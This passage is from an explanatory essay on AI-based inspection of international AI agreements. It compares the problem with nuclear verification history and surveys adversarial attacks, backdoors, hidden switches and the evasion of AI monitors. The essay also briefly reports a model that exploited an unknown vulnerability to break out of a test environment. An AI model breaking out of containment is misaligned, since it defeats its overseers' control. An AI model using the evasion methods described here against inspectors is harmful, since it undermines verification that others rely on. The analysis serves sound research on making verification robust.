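# Can AI inspectors verify agreements when the inspected party can craft adversarial inputs?

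## What would an AI inspector do, and what can the inspected party see and change?

Verification, in arms control, means checking whether the parties to an agreement follow its rules. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would need it, as nuclear treaties did, because a state that keeps to the limits while its rival secretly breaks them ends up weaker. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but neither dares to go first. One proposal is to check such an agreement with an AI inspector, a trained model that examines evidence at the inspected site and releases only a verdict. The model could be anything from a simple classifier to a language-model agent. The worry is that the inspected party prepares much of what the inspector reads, and may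 have practised on a copy of the inspector.

The idea has had a practical audience since July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, which had 1,324 signatures according to Willison (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow it deliberately. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to experts, no company can credibly slow down alone, so the laboratories want neutral guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

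### The prover and the verifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security. The prover is the inspected party, which must show that it complies but may be cheating. The verifier is the party that wants the proof. A prover could be a company, or a government that is responsible for the companies on its territory. A verifier could be a rival government or an international body. In a treaty between two rival states, each state is both prover and verifier.

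The prover and the verifier each pose a danger to the other. Baker and colleagues distinguish several ways the prover may hide violations. It can lie about what its computers did. It can describe a forbidden activity honestly and hope that nobody notices. Or it can leave the activity out of its declarations and run it on chips the verifier knows about or in a data centre hidden from the verifier. An AI inspector at a known site may catch all of these except activity in a hidden data centre. Detecting that depends on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and tracking chips from the factory onwards.

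The verifier might steal secrets. The most valuable are a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine futures in which a government guards its AI code and weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. A prover therefore least wants to show the evidence that would best establish compliance.

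Scher and Thiergart assume that the inspected party is a well-resourced state actively trying to subvert the inspection. Baker and colleagues add that the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all be working together under government direction. The verifier therefore can't trust any of them, whereas ordinary computer security usually relies on trusting at least one.

### Fixed programs, people and models

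Who, or what, should look at the evidence? Baker and colleagues compare three candidates.

A hard-coded test is a program that fixes every step of the analysis in advance. Both sides can read it and agree on what it does. But its programmers must anticipate what a prover will try, in code and data they have not yet seen, which is hard even if the agreement requires the prover to submit everything in a set format.

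Human auditors can improvise new tests when a result looks odd, but every intermediate result they see reveals some of the prover's information. The parties can limit what auditors see, with options ranging from unlimited access to a single yes or no. Baker and colleagues also mention the extreme option of physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it.

An AI auditor can also improvise, and the parties can wipe its memory when it finishes. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, emphasizes this difference from human inspectors. People can later recall what they noticed, whereas programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the job requires, and both sides can check that code byte by byte. His argument is stronger for a conventional program than for a trained model, because two rivals can confirm that they hold identical weights but cannot tell from those weights how the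 model will behave on every possible input.

The other attractions of AI inspectors are the volume of material they could review and the judgement they could apply. Scher and Thiergart suggest that trusted models could sort through more material, such as surveillance video from data centres, than human inspectors could handle. They also describe an "evaluations bot", built jointly by the two sides, which would run experiments on a rival's model with direct access to its weights and report only a result that reveals no secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that a capable model read a prover's code and training data to see whether they look as expected. Checking whether a file labelled as customer-service transcripts really contains them requires some understanding of the text, unlike counting its words, which a fixed program can easily do.

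In July 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Later developments have weakened the doubt about capability. Nolan reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase, and that OpenAI models had since found an unknown software vulnerability and used it to break out of a test environment. Whether a model stays reliable when someone wants it to fail is a separate question, and Scher and Thiergart make the whole idea conditional on the inspector being competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries.

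A pass-or-fail verdict protects large secrets very well, but small ones less so. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, come to about 6.5 trillion bits at the usual precision. A verifier who rigged the inspector to leak them through one verdict a day would need nearly 18 billion years. But a rigged verdict could reveal in a single day whether a rival's newest model is above a certain size, which is one reason the prover will want to know exactly what the inspector computes.

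### A data centre that may run models but not train them

Suppose two rival states agree that each one's declared data centre may run AI models but not train them. Training adjusts a model's weights, over weeks or months, to make it more capable. Running a model, called inference, uses the weights to answer requests without changing them. A sealed computer at each site holds an AI inspector. Every day the inspector receives power readings from the machines, logs of the jobs they ran, and files containing the code, samples of the data, and the operator's description of each job. Only its answer, "compliant" or "violation", leaves the room.

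The rule is hard to check because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, training and inference use the same basic arithmetic. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computations inside data centres are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort. How much an AI inspector could help depends on the evidence it has, and the prover has much more control over some of that evidence than over the rest.

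The inspected party has the most control over documents. It writes the job descriptions, code comments and data labels, and can write false ones as easily as true ones. Code and data files are only a little harder to manipulate, since they must still appear to do something. Baker and colleagues give examples of what a malicious prover might submit: a program that loads results computed earlier while appearing to produce them, code padded with unnecessary instructions so that a job seems to need more computing than it does, and forbidden biological data disguised as something else.

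The prover can also forge logs, since its own software generates them automatically on its own machines. Chips have built-in counters that record how much work they have done, and Baker and colleagues remark that a verifier who trusted those counters would not need external sensors to estimate it. Forging logs takes more care than writing a false description, because the entries have to agree with one another and with everything else the inspector sees. A verifier can also pick a random stretch of the log, repeat the computation on hardware it trusts, and check whether the results match.

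A commitment makes the forger's job harder still. It is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a file. Anyone with the file can compute this short string, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Suppose the operator gives the verifier a fingerprint of each day's log at midnight, and on Friday the verifier asks for Tuesday's log. If the operator has changed even one digit since Tuesday night, the log will not match its fingerprint, so the operator cannot wait to learn which days interest the verifier and alter only those logs. But a log that was already false when the fingerprint was made will still match. Harack therefore wants hardware that the verifier finds credible to generate the fingerprints while the computation is running.

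The prover has least control over physical measurements of the chips' power draw, their heat output, and the amount of data passing between them. The verifier can install its own meters in tamper-evident enclosures, once the prover is satisfied that they are not listening devices. To change a reading without touching the meter, the prover has to change what the machines do, which takes time or computing power, though perhaps not much. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily fake many signals of this kind, for example by training 20% more slowly so that the work looks like inference. This would delay a three-month training run by about three weeks.

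Power readings are also ambiguous when nobody is cheating. According to Baker and colleagues, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a job uses can range from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. A verifier who assumes that the prover runs its machines efficiently will wrongly suspect an honest operator who runs them badly, but allowing for inefficiency gives a dishonest operator room to hide work.

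Data traffic looks like a better signal, because chips training one model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, while chips answering requests only need to pass text in and out. Scher and Thiergart estimated that, in conventional training of Llama 3.1 405B, a group of 128 chips would have to send and receive roughly 131 gigabytes a second, compared with 85 kilobytes a second for the incoming text in inference, a ratio of about 1.5 million to one. They then assumed that a determined cheater could use known techniques to cut the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, which would still leave it at about 150 times the inference figure. They suggest physically limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips so that large-scale training becomes impractically slow. They stress that the estimate is rough. It would also fail if training came to consist mostly of models generating text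 for other models to learn from, since that work is inference.

An AI inspector's ability to read and judge would be most useful for documents and code, but the prover can rewrite those at will. A power reading is comparatively hard to fake, but interpreting it takes little understanding of meaning, so a fairly simple program could do it.

### Error rates, and a prover with its own copy

Two numbers describe how well an inspector performs. Suppose it judges 1,000 days of records from a data centre that broke the agreement by secretly training on 20 of those days. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the inspector flags; if it flags 18 of the 20, the rate is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of compliant cases that it wrongly flags; if it flags 49 of the 980 compliant days, the rate is 5%. Even with these respectable rates, nearly three-quarters of the inspector's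 67 alarms are false. Baker and colleagues list what might follow an ambiguous finding, from a request for clarification to a demand that the prover temporarily shut down the machines. No government would tolerate much of that over 49 days on which it had complied.

These rates also depend on who chose the test cases. A developer might measure the 90% on ordinary training runs that nobody had tried to disguise. The prover in this example doesn't have to submit ordinary ones, and it may know the inspector very well.

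White-box access means full knowledge of a model, including its weights, which lets its holder run a private copy and develop attacks on it. A prover might get this access by theft, but could easily get it through the agreement itself. No state will admit a machine it has not examined to one of its most sensitive sites, because the machine could be used for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that monitoring devices have designs that both sides have vetted, that are the same for everyone and that are open to inspection. If the parties treat the inspector's weights the same way, the prover ends up with a copy. The prover also gets a copy if the same model inspects both states' data centres, since each state holds the model as a verifier and can experiment on it as a prover. Keeping parts of the inspector secret would help, since a prover who knows the tests can,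 as Harack puts it, "teach to the test", but the prover would then have to trust a machine that it has not fully seen.

A prover with a copy of the inspector can test its disguises before submitting anything. Suppose it prepares 1,000 differently disguised versions of the files from a forbidden training run and shows them all to the copy. If the 90% detection rate holds, the copy flags 900 and passes 100. The prover then submits one of the 100 that passed. The detection rate for what it submits is now close to zero, although nobody has tampered with the inspector. This helps a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects not to be caught, because it can largely predict the result beforehand.

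This method suits files well because the inspector receives exactly the file the prover tested. A power reading may differ from the one the prover tested. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, which Baker and colleagues cite as a sign that even the outdoor temperature can matter. A prover can aim for a particular power curve but can't control every fluctuation, so a disguise that barely passed in testing might fail on a warm afternoon.

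## How have nuclear inspectors handled evidence prepared by the other side?

Nuclear inspectors have more than sixty years of experience checking governments that may be cheating and have some control over the evidence. A government could muffle an explosion, hide a banned missile in another missile's container, leave a factory off its declarations, or tamper with the measuring equipment.

### The test ban and the muffled explosion

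In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and seismometer readings at the time did not always distinguish the two. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer. The experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how to decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

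In 1959 four American researchers, Latter, LeLevier, Martinelli and McMillan, argued that an evader could make an explosion look much smaller by setting it off in a large underground cavity. When a bomb is packed tightly into rock, much of its energy goes into melting and deforming the rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy raises the gas pressure instead. If the cavity is big enough, the walls flex and spring back without permanent damage, and the waves are much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times weaker the waves become.

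The theory predicted that a cavity in salt would weaken an explosion's seismic waves by a factor of about 300, according to *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*. This was an official report on Cowboy, a series of chemical explosions that tested the theory. In March 1960, RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* concluded from Cowboy that the Geneva network would apparently miss a 20-kiloton bomb, more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima, if a state set it off in a cavity of a size that already existed.

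Nuclear tests later produced smaller factors. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reviews the few on record. In 1966 the United States fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, in a Mississippi salt cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion. The factor was about 72. This isn't strictly comparable with RAND's 300, which compared a cavity in salt with an ordinary explosion in a different rock, but a calculation made for Sterling just before the test had predicted about 125. In 1976 the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres across at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The explosion was too large for the cavity to decouple more than partly, and the factor was 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling still put the Azgir factor at 50 to 65.

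Decoupling worked, but its advocates had overestimated its effect. To fully decouple a five-kiloton explosion in salt, a country would also have to dig a cavity about 73 metres across, some 900 metres down, without being noticed. Decoupling is also less effective on high-frequency waves. For a 10-kiloton explosion, the National Research Council gives a calculated decoupling factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only about 15 at 10 cycles per second, a frequency that modern seismometers can record across most of Russia. The Council's seismologists judged that countries of concern to the United States could not credibly hide tests of one to ten kilotons in this way.

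The negotiators of 1963 did not have most of this evidence. The United States had at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to visit about a fifth of the unidentified tremors. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three a year later. By February 1963 the American figure was down to seven, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, and Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy would have considered six or even five. The Soviet Union would not go above three. At the same rate, seven visits would have covered about 7% of the unidentified tremors and three about 3%, although inspectors would have picked the most suspicious ones.

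The three governments never agreed on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground tests legal. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither three nor seven came from a seismologist, and each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Decoupling added to that doubt. Opponents of a full ban could assume the geology and engineering most favourable to a cheat, while supporters could stress how hard decoupling would be, and both were making technical claims. Better seismometers might have narrowed the argument, but they would not have removed the Soviet objection to inspectors. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that visitors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

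The argument over decoupling continues. In February 2026 the US State Department accused China of using it to hide a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, which China denied. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty, recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. CTBTO (2026) put both far below the size at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear explosion, about 500 tonnes of TNT. The network therefore could not settle the case, though everyone knew roughly where its limit lay beforehand. The treaty provides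 other ways to investigate smaller events, but nobody can use them because it has not yet entered into force.

### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres. Inspection was difficult because the two missiles had an identical first stage (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*) and both travelled by truck. The same factory at Votkinsk had made both, and The Moscow Times (2012) describes how American inspectors there had to make sure that no SS-20 left inside a slightly larger SS-25. In the field the missiles sat in sealed canisters, and the Soviet Union did not want to open every canister for the Americans.

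The negotiators found that inspectors could tell the missiles apart from outside by measuring the neutrons that warheads give off, which pass through the canister wall. The SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 had one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s, and recorded the neutron pattern of each missile. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections the team measured canisters and compared the results with the benchmark. A missile counted as permitted if its reading differed by 50% or less; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister.

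Regardless of the readings, the team could also choose one canister at random and have it opened. Counting warheads is only an indirect way to identify a missile, so an SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed the neutron test, but inspectors would have recognized it once the canister was open. At a base with nine canisters and one hidden SS-20, a random choice would have a one in nine chance of finding it. If the Soviet side hid a missile this way in ten such inspections, the chance of being caught at least once would rise to about 69%.

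The inspected side also knew the instrument well. Soviet escorts watched every measurement and kept their own copy of the data. START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, went further. Its inspection rules, in the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, required inspectors to give the other side one of almost every item for each detector model, to examine or buy. This is close to giving a prover white-box access. But a neutron counter does a simple job, and knowing how it works doesn't change how many neutrons a warhead emits. To change the reading, the inspected side had to add shielding, remove a warhead, or interfere with the counter.

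### Declared material and undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Its inspections, called safeguards, begin with the state's own declarations. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that each facility submits an itemized list of its nuclear material, including type, quantity, form and location. A plant that began the year with 500 kilograms, received 100 and shipped 80 should have 520. Inspectors take their own measurements, and if they find only 510, they need to know whether the difference comes from measurement error, an accounting mistake or theft.

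Between inspectors' visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record who moved what. An operator could try to defeat any one of these checks, but it would then have to make its false account agree with the others. Krawec credits the system's success to the IAEA's practice of comparing what a state reports with what inspectors collect, and both with outside information such as trade data, news reports and tips from other governments.

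None of this helps if the forbidden work is somewhere else. Before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on the facilities that states declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) records that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The most serious case was Iraq, which came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq didn't need to falsify the accounts at its declared facilities to hide its other work, because accounting for declared material could not detect it.

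Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their ordinary safeguards. Under it, a state also declares some facilities without nuclear material, such as those next to nuclear sites, and the IAEA can inspect a suspect location with much less political difficulty. The IAEA still relies heavily on national intelligence agencies to suggest where to look. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, or of the strongest systems for missile treaties and test bans. This record is encouraging but limited, because it contains only a few known attempts at serious cheating and would not include any that went undetected.

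### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Missile treaties have mostly counted missiles, bombers and submarines, and assigned a number of warheads to each. A treaty that limited warheads themselves would require inspectors to confirm that an object in a closed container is a warhead. Otherwise a state could dismantle fakes and keep the real ones. A warhead's gamma rays can identify it, but they also reveal details of its design, which states guard closely.

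American laboratories tried to solve this with an information barrier, equipment that makes the secret measurement inside a closed system and shows the inspector only a simple result. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, divide the designs into two families. An attribute system checks general properties, such as whether the object contains more than two kilograms of plutonium. A template system compares the object with a recording of a warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. Template systems are harder to cheat, but they require a genuine warhead to record. The usual suggestion is to pick one at random from missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to rely on fake warheads for its defense.

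Brookhaven National Laboratory developed an early system, CIVET, from 1988. A germanium detector measured the gamma rays, and a custom-built circuit board analysed them. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a deliberately primitive machine. It had no operating system, and all its memory sat on four removable cards. One held the program, and another, supplied by the inspecting side, held check data for that program. The board compared each instruction with the check data before running it, and stopped if they did not match. A third card, controlled by the host, held the template, and the fourth was working memory that lost its contents when the power went off.

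Sandia National Laboratories built TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, between 1999 and 2001. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, sets out how it worked:

1. The host and the inspector each entered a random number, and the machine combined them to make a pair of cryptographic keys.
2. The machine measured a reference warhead, stored the result as a template, and signed it with the private key. Anyone who later altered the template would invalidate the signature.
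3. When another object arrived, the machine checked the signature with the public key and measured the object's gamma rays. It sorted them into 16 bands of energy, ignored two that were too unreliable, and compared the rest with the template.
4. A "red" processor handled all the secret data. It passed the result to a separate "black" processor, which could send only unclassified messages to the display.

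Each energy band had its own tolerance. The band containing a characteristic gamma ray of uranium-235 allowed for 1% uncertainty, while a band affected by americium, whose amount varies in plutonium, allowed for 20%. Two governments can negotiate over a table of 14 tolerances. Yan and Glaser report that TRIS reliably identified several types of weapon and component in tests at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons.

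The device still had to satisfy two governments with opposite fears. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, distinguishes the two checks this requires. Certification is how the host satisfies itself that the equipment does not reveal secrets, whether through the display, stray radio signals or something as subtle as the length of a measurement. A short measurement, for instance, could indicate a strong source. Authentication is how the inspector satisfies itself that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has altered it. (In ordinary computer security the word usually means checking a user's identity.)

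The two checks conflict. To certify a machine, the host wants to examine it closely, perhaps with no inspector in the room, which gives the host a good opportunity to tamper with it. Once the machine has measured a real warhead, the host won't let the inspector take it away and dismantle it, because it might still contain secrets. Seager expected future treaties to make the inspector's job harder, because hosts would probably insist on supplying any equipment that measured warheads. Under the INF Treaty and START, inspectors had brought their own detectors.

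Inspectors do have some defences. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously, so an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter, and choosing some finished machines at random to examine destructively in a laboratory. TRIS sat in a welded steel case, and Seager describes a scanner that used electrical currents to look for signs that someone had drilled into such a case and repaired it. The inspector could also have the machine compute a hash of its software and compare it with the hash of a trusted copy.

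Ordinary testing, though, will not find what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", a feature that makes the machine behave correctly in tests and give false results in use. Vanier and colleagues report that Russian weapons experts who studied CIVET with Brookhaven thought of a way to trigger one. A host might put a small radioactive label on a fake warhead, and altered software would recognize the label and show a pass. The team also listed memory chips disguised as other components and a hidden radiation source behind the wall as possible ways to cheat.

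In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to detect tampering with radiation detectors. They assumed the host could defeat seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. In one of their attacks, malicious code replaced functions in a standard software library while the detector was running. The code duplicated 10% of the gamma-ray counts during a known inspection period, so a host could remove 10% of the nuclear material from a weapon and still get the expected reading. A hash of the analysis program would have missed this because the program had not changed.

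Their defence was to run the detector through a secret sequence of random settings before handing it over, and to repeat the sequence when it came back. Radioactive decay is random, so two honest measurements never match exactly. Vavrek and colleagues therefore compared the spectra channel by channel:

χ²/ν = (1/J) × Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

Here J is the number of energy channels, 1,024 in their detector, and pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in channel j before and after. The denominator is the squared difference expected from chance alone. A result near 1 means the spectra agree, and one well above 1 suggests tampering. In tests with a laboratory source in place of a warhead, the method detected both kinds of attack they tried. It should work less well against a switch that responds only to one very specific signal, such as a particular radioactive label, because random settings are unlikely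 to reproduce that signal.

Vavrek and colleagues say that authentication "remains an open problem in arms control". Hardware is difficult to authenticate as well as software. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can yet physically inspect every part of a modern digital chip, whose features are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. The paper describes a barrier built from analog electronics, which are much easier to check, and reports using it to tell highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium. Another proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, has the host supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supply the software that runs on it. A zero-knowledge protocol for warheads would avoid recording the secret at all.

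Governments have not gone nearly as far as the laboratories. Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons until it expired in February 2026, inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. To authenticate a counter, they mostly checked that it responded to a test source.

### Machine learning in today's treaty bodies

Treaty bodies already use machine learning, but mostly to help people decide what to look at. The IAEA has a database of news, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material about nuclear activities, which it updates twice a day. Krawec reports that a model ranks each item by likely relevance and analysts then confirm or discard it by hand. The agency wants to use AI more. IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* describes a January 2025 meeting on how AI could improve safeguards,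 and *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists AI tools among the capabilities the agency is seeking.

Video surveillance gives a model more influence over what inspectors see. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, is introducing a tool that picks out the events in camera footage that a person should review. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cuts the number of events for manual review by 98% and still finds everything that matters. An operator who learned what the software ignores would have good reason to make a theft look like an event it filters out.

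The CTBTO's data centre in Vienna uses NET-VISA, a program based on statistical learning, to help work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Human analysts review the resulting list. An evader could try to mislead such a program by muffling an explosion or timing it to coincide with an earthquake, but those tricks would have caused problems for the analysts even without the program.

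No one appears to have published a test in which someone deliberately tried to deceive the models that the IAEA, Euratom or the CTBTO use. Treaty bodies may have run such tests privately, and would have good reason not to publish the results. The nearest published work concerns a different part of the nuclear industry. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) describes attacks on neural networks that stand in for slower simulations of heat and coolant flow in a reactor, and recommends such attacks as a routine test before anyone relies on a model of this kind. Machine learning has been used successfully in safeguards, but that is not yet evidence that it works against an inspected party trying to fool it.

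### What an AI inspector would inherit

An AI inspector that releases only a verdict is an information barrier. It would need both certification and authentication, and authentication would be harder than it was for TRIS. A hidden switch in a trained model, called a backdoor, can be spread through the model's weights without any suspicious chip or line of code. CIVET's designers made their machine simple so that Russian experts could understand all of it, but nobody can fully understand the billions of weights in a language model.

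The practical habits of nuclear inspectors would still be useful, such as choosing sites and files at random, comparing a declaration with evidence from elsewhere, and treating a suspicious reading as a reason to open the canister rather than as proof of a violation. Daley also cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system of the 1996 test ban. He thinks that is too slow for AI, and proposes short rounds of joint tests to learn what each method can detect and what information it leaks.

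Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI training need be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. But he was considering checks built into chips, and inspections to count those chips and make sure nobody had tampered with them. The nuclear comparison works best for physical things like these. It is weaker for a model that reads code and documents, and decoupling shows most clearly why.

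The National Research Council concludes that decoupling in salt can reduce an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of at most about 70, however large the cavity. A perfectly decoupled one-kiloton test should therefore produce about the same signal as an ordinary 15-ton explosion, so a network that can detect 15 tons in a region can detect that test. An evader would also find it hard to practise, because every rehearsal would itself be a nuclear explosion that the other side might detect. Past tests offer little guidance, since the only nearly complete decoupling on record was a single small explosion, and the models built on it were badly wrong about Azgir.

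Nobody has a comparable figure for how far a disguise could reduce a trained model's detection rate. A developer can measure how often the model catches the disguises in a test set, but the next disguise may exploit an error that nobody has found. An inspected party with its own copy of the model can search for such errors in private.

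## How easily can someone who holds a model fool it?

Someone who holds a model's weights can find its errors much more efficiently than by preparing 1,000 disguises and keeping the ones that pass. They can use the weights to calculate which changes to an input will move the model's answer, and in which direction. Researchers have studied such attacks since about 2013, first on image classifiers and later on language models.

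### The attack as a search

An attacker starts with an input x whose correct answer is y, and looks for the change δ that makes the model f as wrong as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ in Δ

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. In the data-centre example, x is the record of a day's forbidden training and y is "violation". Δ contains every change the prover can make to that record without ruining the training or contradicting evidence it does not control.

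A simple inspector shows why the search so often succeeds. Suppose it reads a data centre's power draw at 1,000 moments in the day, multiplies each reading by a weight of 0.01, adds the results, and reports a violation if the total is above 5. A day of forbidden training scores 5.6. The prover then lowers every reading by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but together they lower it by 1.0, to 4.6, and the day passes. To get the same score by changing a single reading, the prover would have to lower it by 100.

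Random errors of the same size would barely move the score. If each reading rose or fell by 0.1 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03. The inspector could work well with noisy meters for years and still fail the first time someone pushed all the readings the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in 2014 to explain why tiny changes to a picture could fool a neural network. If some weights are negative, an attacker who wants to lower the score raises the features with negative weights and lowers the rest. When no feature can change by more than ε, the largest possible shift is ε × Σ|wᵢ|, where Σ|wᵢ| is the sum of the weights' sizes, so more features usually mean a larger shift.

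In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so an attacker can't read each feature's effect directly from the weights. The attacker instead uses the gradient, a list showing how much the model's score would rise or fall if each feature of the current input increased slightly. An attacker who has the weights can compute the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Without the weights, it would take roughly one run per feature. The attacker nudges every feature in the helpful direction, pulls back any that have gone past the limit, computes a new gradient, and repeats. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), producing one adversarial image takes dozens of forward and backward passes, which is trivial for anyone able to train a large model.

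Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection, because an input that fools one model often fools another that learned the same task, since both rely on similar features. Suppose the prover cannot get the simple inspector's weights, so it trains a stand-in whose weights have the same sizes but the right signs for only 75% of the features. An attack built on the stand-in moves three-quarters of the features the right way and a quarter the wrong way. It therefore shifts the real inspector's score by 0.5, which is half the full effect but about 16 times what random errors would achieve.

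Transfer between real models is less predictable. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which testers hid instructions in web pages and refined them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The company then ran the same attacks on newer models. They worked on Claude Fable 5.1 in 10 of 110 test environments without extra safeguards, and in none with the strongest safeguards. A prover with a copy of the target model could test which of its attacks work before using them, but a prover relying on transfer could not.

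### A decade of broken image defences

Researchers proposed many defences for image classifiers, and other researchers kept breaking them. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. The following year, with Athalye, they examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless, for example by adding a rounding step or some randomness, so the standard attack stalled and the defences looked strong. They found ways to approximate the missing gradient, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen more defences, several of which had survived attacks that their designers believed to be adaptive, meaning tailored to the defence.

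One defense, adversarial training, has held up reasonably well. During training, developers use the model's current weights to generate attacks and teach it the correct answer to each. But this protects the model only against the kind of change to the input that the developers trained against.

Most researchers use a public leaderboard called RobustBench to compare how well models resist adversarial inputs. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. The attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which a person would barely notice. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. An ordinary classifier scores close to zero.

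The best scores have risen slowly. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces part of the leaderboard from March 2026, including a 2020 model with a robust accuracy of about 66%. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, at about 74%, a gain of roughly eight percentage points in four years. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in this category, none of them published after 2024. Perhaps researchers have moved on to language models rather than reached a limit, but the problem remains unsolved even for images 32 pixels wide and changes that people can hardly see.

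Robust accuracy also depends on how one defines a small change. *Auto-ART* found that ten leading models lost an average of 23.5 percentage points when it counted the worst result across several definitions. Even 74% robust accuracy would be poor for an inspector. If an attack can disguise about one violation in four, a prover with a copy of the model needs to try only about four different records on average to find one that passes.

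### Twelve defences for language models

Text is harder to attack with gradients than images are, because an attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but has to replace one word with another. Even a small change of wording can alter a model's answer unpredictably. One well-known gradient attack runs for 500 steps and queries the model 512 times at each step. It therefore takes 256,000 queries to find a string of about 20 words or word fragments, and that string often fails to fool the model.

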